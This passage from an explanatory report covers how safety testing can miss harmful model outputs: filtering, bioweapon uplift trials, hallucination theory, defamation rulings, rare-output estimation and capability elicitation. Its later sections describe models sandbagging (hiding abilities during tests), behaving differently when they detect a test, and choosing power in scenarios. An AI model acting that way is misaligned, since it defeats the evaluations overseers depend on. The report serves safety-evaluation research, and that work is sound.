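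Weapons fit this account less well. They also have a specific appearance, and they made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the unmodified corpus. That corpus raised the rate of unsafe output by 4.1 percentage points, but weapons accounted for only 0.8 of those points. One possible reason is that the filter left harmless pictures of similar objects, such as kitchen knives, but Friedrich and colleagues didn't test this.

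The medical experiments cast doubt on the idea in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering removes precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus. Medicine is a large subject that appears in many kinds of document, but token filtering still brought exam scores close to chance. Success seems to depend more on whether the filter finds the relevant passages, including single phrases in texts about something else.

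The boundary between facts and combinations also depends on the model, because a model may be able to infer a missing fact from others. In the experiment with City 50337, a model identified a city from scattered distances, although no document named it. None of the filtering experiments separated facts that the remaining texts imply from facts that they don't. The language models trained from scratch had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they were probably poor at making such inferences.

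Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They measured effectiveness by comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones, and the gap between the two can widen while both improve. A much larger filtered model could know far less medicine than its unfiltered counterpart and still work out more of it than the small models they tested.

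## When an unseen output does harm

The filtering experiments tested whether models could still produce material that developers had tried to remove, not whether that material would hurt anyone. Some outputs absent from the training data are harmful and some are not, and the same is true of outputs that appear in it.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | The words of a nursery rhyme | A private person's home address, copied from a leaked customer list |
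| Unseen | A sonnet about a dishwasher | A false claim that a named teacher went to prison for theft |

Most unseen outputs are harmless, since nearly every long answer is new in wording. How much novelty adds to the danger of a harmful one depends on how the harm comes about. There are three main routes:

1. Help with a harmful act: someone uses the output to do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system.
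2. A wrong in itself: making or publishing the output already wrongs someone, as with a fake intimate image of a real person or a defamatory statement.
3. Harm through reliance: the output hurts someone who trusts it, such as a patient who follows bad medical advice.

One output can do harm in several of these ways. A false report that a restaurant poisoned its guests defames the owner and misleads customers.

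### Dangerous information and what a model adds

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists several kinds from Bostrom's paper. A data hazard is specific data that creates a risk, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous material that is already known.

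Language models are more likely to create some kinds than others. An idea can fit in one sentence, so a model might reach it by drawing a conclusion that its training data supports but doesn't state. A blueprint needs many exact details, all of them correct, and the filtering experiments suggest that models rarely recover such details when the corpus lacks them. An attention hazard requires no new information, because a model can create one by picking out a single relevant page from thousands.

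Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes defamation and false medical advice and fits only harm that comes from helping someone with a harmful act.

For that kind of harm, the usual measure is how much the model adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk. For open-weight models, it means the increase in risk from deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing it. An assessor should specify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and show how much the release adds. The next steps are to consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk and to state the assumptions and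 uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, but they expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

By this standard, a model that recites a dangerous page from a popular website adds little. An unseen output can add much more, because nobody can look it up. Its facts don't have to be new, since a model can also add something by combining scattered documents for a beginner.

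An assessor who compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a large rise in risk over several releases. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a harmful project 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it did. Each increase is small, but together they raise the chance of success about 2.6-fold.

### What the uplift trials found

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in AI safety research as an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI, with a focus on whether the increase adds to risk. A typical trial gives some participants a model and others only the internet, then compares their results.

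Early trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other companies it assessed.

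*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to stricter safety measures for Claude Opus 4. In the paper's own study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, they also did better than experts who had the internet but no models, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the best available answers.

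All of this work took place on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Everyone had internet access, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025.

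Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

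Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Recruiting enough people to detect smaller effects takes a lot of work. For a study in four weapons-related fields, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports inviting more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams.

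One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this only partly explained the results. In one task, participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle.

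But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a correct combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

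Two later trials compared one model with another. Reflection AI gave ten novices its model Beam and ten others Kimi K3, which was already available, and had an expert grade the plans the novices wrote in five hours. The results weren't statistically significant and included a large outlier. No group worked without a model, so the trial can't support the company's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It could show only whether one model helped more than the other, and with ten people in each group it could have missed a substantial difference.

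Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. The online summary *Section 2* reports that they averaged 4.3 critical failures each, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People who used Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6, which is fewer than with Opus 4.6, so a difference of about one failure may be noise.

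### Can the user tell a correct procedure from a false one?

Even a striking output may be far from a usable weapon. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program, which then generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. This took six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). But some of the predictions may be wrong, some of the molecules may be impractical to make, and the list doesn't show which. The magazine adds that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

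The same difficulty applies to instructions, and it supports a general argument that unseen dangerous procedures are worth less than published ones:

1. If a procedure appears nowhere in print, the user has no tested version to compare it with.
2. Models write false procedures as fluently as correct ones.
3. A user who needs the model's help usually can't tell them apart.
4. Trying out each procedure costs time and money and risks discovery or injury.

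Hong and colleagues offer some support for the third step, suggesting that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. The notebooks that Rodriguez and colleagues examined are consistent with this, as 31 of the 60 participants used the wrong materials or method in their final attempt.

The three replies are that experts, experiments or tools can do the checking. For example, suppose one in ten of a model's procedures works, and testing each takes a month. A user who can't judge them needs ten months on average to find one that works. An expert who recognises every working procedure and rejects nine in ten of the others needs about two months. The argument is therefore much weaker for a skilled group than for a lone beginner, although the skilled group also needed less help to begin with.

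Experiments can replace expert judgement when they are quick and cheap. Software is the clearest case, because a programmer can run an attack program on a test machine and see at once whether it works. Biology experiments take longer. Few participants in the laboratory trial finished in eight weeks, even though they had unlimited attempts.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people overestimate how much inexperience protects against misuse. It estimates that beginners can learn basic manual techniques within weeks and learn to recognise common failures within weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. If an unseen procedure is truly new, nobody has documented how it fails, so checking it requires the skill that takes longest to learn.

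Software tools may eventually do some of this work. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, but no equivalent exists for a laboratory procedure. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test that comes closer. The model has to predict whether experiments will support given hypotheses, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. A model that did both well could reject many bad procedures before anyone tried them. But a simulation may leave out whatever makes the real experiment fail, and a model that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes.

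Better models also weaken the argument, even when the user can't judge the procedures. If nine in ten work, that user needs only a little more than a month to find one that does.

The argument is weakest when the dangerous knowledge is already published and the model mainly explains it, because the user can check the explanation against those sources. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. The company's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work.

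### Why false statements are the easiest unseen outputs to reach

An output doesn't have to be correct to defame someone or mislead a reader, so outputs that do this are much easier to reach than a working procedure, which does have to be correct. For example, a model that doesn't know a minor poet's birthday can give any of 364 wrong dates. This can happen without anyone searching for a special prompt, and often without anyone wanting a false answer.

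Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining alone pushes models towards such inventions. Their theorem applies to calibrated models and to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability occur in real text about as often as that probability implies.

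Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays it states only once. Under the Good-Turing estimate, there is about a 20% chance (200 in 1,000) that the next such statement from the same source will give a person's birthday that the corpus doesn't contain. A fact that appears once could easily have been absent, so a large number of such facts suggests that many similar ones are missing.

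A calibrated model has to match this pattern, so about 20% of its own birthday statements will also be absent from the corpus. But the model has no information about the missing birthdays, and there are far more wrong dates than right ones. Nearly all of these new statements will therefore be false. In simplified form, the theorem is

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small error terms

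A model that only repeated birthdays from its corpus would avoid these errors, but it would predict real text less well, because new people keep appearing in it.

The result holds even if the training data contain no errors, but it depends on other assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is very large compared with the number of unseen possibilities, and that Kalai and Vempala need a further assumption to avoid this. The theorem describes pretraining, and Kalai and Vempala expect that post-training can reduce the errors. They find no similar statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear several times in the corpus, or facts that follow from a rule, such as sums.

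The sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), extends the analysis to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It counts prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know", instead of facts seen once. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it. The paper also describes other sources of error, such as false claims in the training data and models poorly suited to a task like counting letters.

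Experiments support the general pattern but not an exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined how invention varies with calibration and with facts seen only once in training. The strength of the relationship changed considerably with model type, model size and the data.

These results suggest that a language model is more likely to make false claims about people who appear only once or twice in its training data than about celebrities. Filtering the data does little to protect these people, because a developer can't delete a false claim that isn't in any document, and deleting the few accurate documents about a person may leave the model with even less information about them.

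### When the output itself is the wrong

A fake intimate image of a real person is unseen almost by definition, because it shows a scene that never took place. Anyone who knows the person can recognise them, so no expert has to check the image. Making or sharing it is wrong whether or not anyone believes it is real.

Defamation depends more on what readers believe, as *Walters v. OpenAI* shows. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the details. The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. Riehl then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but after repeated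 requests it produced a summary. The summary falsely said that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms mentioned possible errors, and Riehl established within an hour and a half that the claim was false.
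- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that the company knew the claim was false or likely to be false, and had not done so.
- Walters admitted to having suffered no damage.

Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a model known to make false statements. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been. Goldman (2025) also reads the ruling as rejecting automatic liability for every invented statement in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. But Walters lost in large part because the person who read the claim was unusually well informed. He would have had a much stronger case if the reader had believed it and cancelled a contract with him.

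The Regional Court of Munich took a stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had falsely connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary injunction against repeating the claims. Google argued that users could check the results for themselves, but the court rejected this argument, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

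The novelty of the claims counted against Google. The court treated them as Google's own statements partly because none of the linked sources connected the publishers with the scams. Google has announced an appeal. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in the United States, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go ahead in July 2026. The judge has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

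### When someone relies on a false answer

Being unable to check an answer makes a dangerous procedure less useful to an attacker, but it also makes false advice more dangerous to an honest user. A single answer can be enough to cause harm.

Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined after citing court cases that a model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up but didn't. Businesses face a similar problem when a chatbot makes up a company policy and a customer acts on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost.

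Medical advice is harder for a user to check, and the consequences can be worse. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a California lawsuit in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led to a delay in seeking care, until the pastor suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If the allegation is true, the advice did harm even if every sentence in it had a precedent in the training data. It was dangerous because it was wrong for this patient, whose symptoms no training document could have described.

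## What this means for testing models

Developers test models for harmful answers before release. A test that finds none shows only that such answers are rare under the test's conditions, and rare answers still appear when millions of people use a model.

How rare follows from the same bound as for repeated failures at a mathematics problem. If n independent requests produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the probability p of such an answer is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

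(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 requests without a harmful answer, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million similar requests a day could give up to 30,000 harmful answers a day without contradicting the test. The true number could also be zero. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need to test 300 million requests without getting a harmful answer.

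The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will send. Sending 100 requests 100 times each also gives 10,000 answers, but it is a much weaker test. If 2% of users' requests always led to harm, a random set of 100 requests would include none of them 13% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the test uses the same settings as the real service and that the judge, whether a person or a program, recognises every harmful answer. A judge that catches only half of them doubles the bound. The bound doesn't cover people who search for prompts that produce harmful answers, because their requests aren't a random sample of ordinary use.

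### Testing on real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how well test results predict a model's behaviour in real use. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies in this test with the rate after the model's release. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

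Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, such as hateful or sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

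The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The method predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the past conversations were a fairly good sample of later ones.

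Even a test of this size misses rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. At 100 million requests a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur ten times a day, but it would appear in only about one in ten tests of a million conversations.

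Models are also less likely to identify real conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, finding no harmful behaviour in that test can't support any bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so public conversations are a weaker but still useful substitute.

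### Estimating what is too rare to observe

Some methods can estimate the probability of an event without waiting for it to happen at its natural rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formally defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has a certain property, when the inputs come from a precisely described source and the probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

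"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests ways to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token a model's top choice. One kind of method searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the estimate for having searched. The other fits a curve to the model's internal scores and extends it to values that never came up. The tests used three very small models, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

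Searching and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and searching did better. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching can fail where extrapolation would work. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, so they are far from a test of harmful paragraphs.

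In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the search approach to whole answers. They estimated the elicitation probability, r, of a harmful answer to a given request. For some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

Their method, importance sampling, has three steps:

1. Use activation steering to make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
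2. Sample k answers from the copy and have a judge program mark each as harmful or not.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it.

The estimate is

r ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / P\*(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is its probability under the original model and P\* its probability under the copy. If the copy writes an answer with a probability of 1 in 10 and the original with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The weights matter because steering can produce behaviour that users of the original model would almost never see.

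The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers in that many. It works badly when the copy differs too much from the original model, because a few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blended the copy with the original or switched back to it after the first few tokens.

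They also measured how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per request. The table shows, for three safety-trained open models, the share of 313 harmful requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, greedy decoding | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. False alarms probably can't explain all the results, since the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, but the exact shares are uncertain.

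A low r for one phrasing of a request doesn't mean r is low for other phrasings, because ordinary rewordings sometimes changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. A tester therefore has to sample phrasings as well as answers. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that don't write out their reasoning first.

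For closed models, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only prompts and answers. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(severe given the last level)

The program splits a rare event into more likely steps, so an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps of 1 in 10. It samples prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, looks for similar prompts and repeats. With as few as 200 answers, it estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers. It also estimated how often the ten open-weight models produced repetitive answers.

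Eshra and colleagues contrast this with red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model fail. Red-teaming can show where a failure exists, but not how likely it is. Their estimates apply only to the prompts their program generates, which are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule rather than requests from real users. The estimates varied substantially with the rule used, and the researchers warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

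### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In a large deployment, much of the risk can come from a few unusual requests that a small test is unlikely to include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst of these will be by measuring r for every test request, including those that produced no harmful answer, and studying how the largest value grows with the number of requests.

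They first convert each r into a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises as r rises. For the highest scores, the relationship is roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Under this formula, −log r shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose r is 1 in a million for the top request in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the top request in 1,000, so −log r has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts an r of about 1 in 460 for the top request in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the top request in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

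Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used small samples of these requests to predict the highest r in much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest r among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and four models, 72% of forecasts were that close.

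The average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

The worst request isn't the only source of risk. The probability of at least one harmful answer among n requests is

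1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Forecasts of such combined chances from 1,000 test requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or about 20-fold.

The method also worked for misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power in a multiple-choice scenario. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points in these tests. But answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

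Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. Popular services receive billions of requests, so a forecast for them must extend the line much further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same source. People who change their requests in response to the model's answers break that assumption. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, another random sample of test requests can give a noticeably different forecast.

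### Stating the effort behind a test

A report that a model "could not" produce something is incomplete unless it states how hard the testers tried. The most obvious measure of effort is the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered either 1.6% or 74% of harmful requests, depending on the number of attempts.

Beginners are worse at recognising a correct answer, so a test with beginners can underestimate what a skilled group would get from the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did poorly on the filtered material by themselves but well when the relevant text was in the prompt, so a test without a search tool would underestimate what the same model could do with one. A test that leaves the parameters unchanged also doesn't cover what people can do with an open-weight model after fine-tuning it.

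A test's search method can also limit which outputs it finds. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of harmful topics a model came up with unprompted levelled off, but the model covered all 100 further topics when given them, so the plateau came from the method rather than the model.

A useful report would state, for example, that biologists with a search tool made 1,000 attempts at each of 200 tasks, without changing the model's parameters, and got no correct answers. Readers need this detail, rather than just a pass or a fail, to calculate an upper bound on the success rate and judge whether an attacker is likely to try harder.

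The prompt also needs a limit, because a tester could put the answer in it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count an ability as the model's own if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a whole French-English dictionary. They note that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an undiscovered prompt might still work.

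### Abilities that prompting misses

Fine-tuning is one way to look for such abilities. To measure how well it works, Greenblatt and colleagues hid known abilities in models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to get the good answers back without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some locked with a different password.

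The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When many of the examples were wrong, performance stayed below the hidden level however many the researchers used. When they had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still restored most of the performance, unless the examples were too poor. This leaves a gap for tasks that the model does better than any person, where testers most need the method but nobody can write good examples.

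*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing. The other team had to identify which ones did. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal states, it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

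Training on a single correct example of the test task nevertheless restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. This is a bigger problem for testing whether a model was sandbagging than for testing what it can do.

Training on examples from other tasks didn't reveal hidden abilities in this study, unlike in the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues. The sandbagging models hid their abilities on only some tasks, and training a model on a task where it was already doing its best didn't bring out the abilities it hid on others. A tester should therefore train on the task being tested. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for their own reasons.

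Adjusting a model's internal states can draw out hidden capabilities as well as fine-tuning does. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested this on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their adjustment restored 94% to 101% of the accuracy that the lock had removed. It required recordings of each model's internal states while it performed honestly, which they collected by running the models with the password. A tester without the password would need another source of honest behaviour. The method failed on models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambled the internal states again after each adjustment.

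Le and colleagues describe tests that rely on prompts as giving a lower bound on what a model can do, and cite an argument that tests which alter the model come closer to an upper bound. Results from November 2026 in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* show that this isn't always so. Fine-tuning raised one password-locked model to at most 39% accuracy, while five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 58%. A version of the same model protected by circuit breaking reached 58% with fine-tuning but only 27% with the examples.

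Since no method worked best every time, a careful tester would try several and report the highest score as a lower bound on what the model can do. For a closed model, a score after fine-tuning can overstate what users can get with prompts. It is still useful to the developer because it reveals abilities that a prompt discovered later might bring out.

### Harmless substitutes for forbidden content

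Some content is illegal to produce even in a test, so researchers test whether a model can produce a harmless substitute, or proxy, such as the picture of a child wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used.

Success on a proxy task doesn't prove that a model can do the forbidden one. A model that draws a child wearing glasses can combine those two concepts, but it may still be unable to make the forbidden picture. Failure on the proxy doesn't rule out that ability either. To infer from the proxy whether a model can make the forbidden picture, testers need a reason to think that the two tasks are about equally hard for the model, and the tasks can differ in several ways.

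A harmless combination used as a proxy for a forbidden one may have parts that are more common in the training data, or the model may have seen the harmless combination itself. A filter aimed at the forbidden material may leave the proxy untouched. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, so a proxy can show what the model is able to produce but not how often it would refuse the real request. To measure refusals, a tester could send the real request and stop the model after a few words. This would show whether it starts to comply, but not whether it could finish.

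Proxies can also stand in for the judgement of an answer. Jones and colleagues compared three ways to measure whether a model gives away dangerous information:

- The probability of one fixed sentence that contains the information. This is cheap to compute, but it misses every other wording.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap and gives higher values, but it assumes that the user can write the start of the model's answer.
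- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. This is closest to what matters and costs the most.

Even the third measure can mislead, since a warning or a wrong set of instructions can also contain the key word. Jones and colleagues used the measures that take less computation for most of their work and checked the method against sampled answers in a smaller experiment. The forecasts were fairly accurate, predicting correctly 75% of the time whether the highest r would exceed one half. This supports the forecasting method but doesn't show that answers with the key word would have helped anyone.

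A tester can check a proxy only against content that is lawful to produce. For example, the tester can try many harmless combinations, some made of common parts and some of rare ones, to see whether r depends on how common the parts are. If it does, the tester can estimate r for a forbidden combination from the frequency of its parts, without producing the combination. If similar combinations give very different results, no single proxy reliably predicts the result for the forbidden one.

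## What this means for restricting outputs

A developer or a government can restrict harmful outputs by controlling the training data, the model's parameters, each answer, or who gets access. The table shows which unseen outputs each restriction can stop and which it misses.

| Restriction | Unseen outputs it can stop | Unseen outputs it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and fingerprints of known material | Altered copies of listed items | Anything that isn't a near-copy |
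| Data filtering | Facts that the remaining texts neither state nor imply | New combinations of permitted parts, and anything the prompt supplies |
| Unlearning | The same facts, as long as nobody retrains the model | Facts that return after a little fine-tuning |
| Refusal training | Most answers to requests that look harmful | Rare failures, and harm the model doesn't recognise |
| Classifiers that judge each output | New items that resemble known harmful ones | Harm that depends on facts outside the text, such as defamation |
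| Limits on who may use a model | Outputs that take many attempts or special permission | Misuse by approved users, and errors that mislead honest ones |
| Withholding the weights | Outputs that users can get only by altering the model | Everything that prompts can produce |

Data filtering, unlearning and refusal training change the model, so their effects remain in a downloaded copy, though fine-tuning can weaken them. Classifiers and account limits are part of the developer's service, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

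### Fingerprints and classifiers

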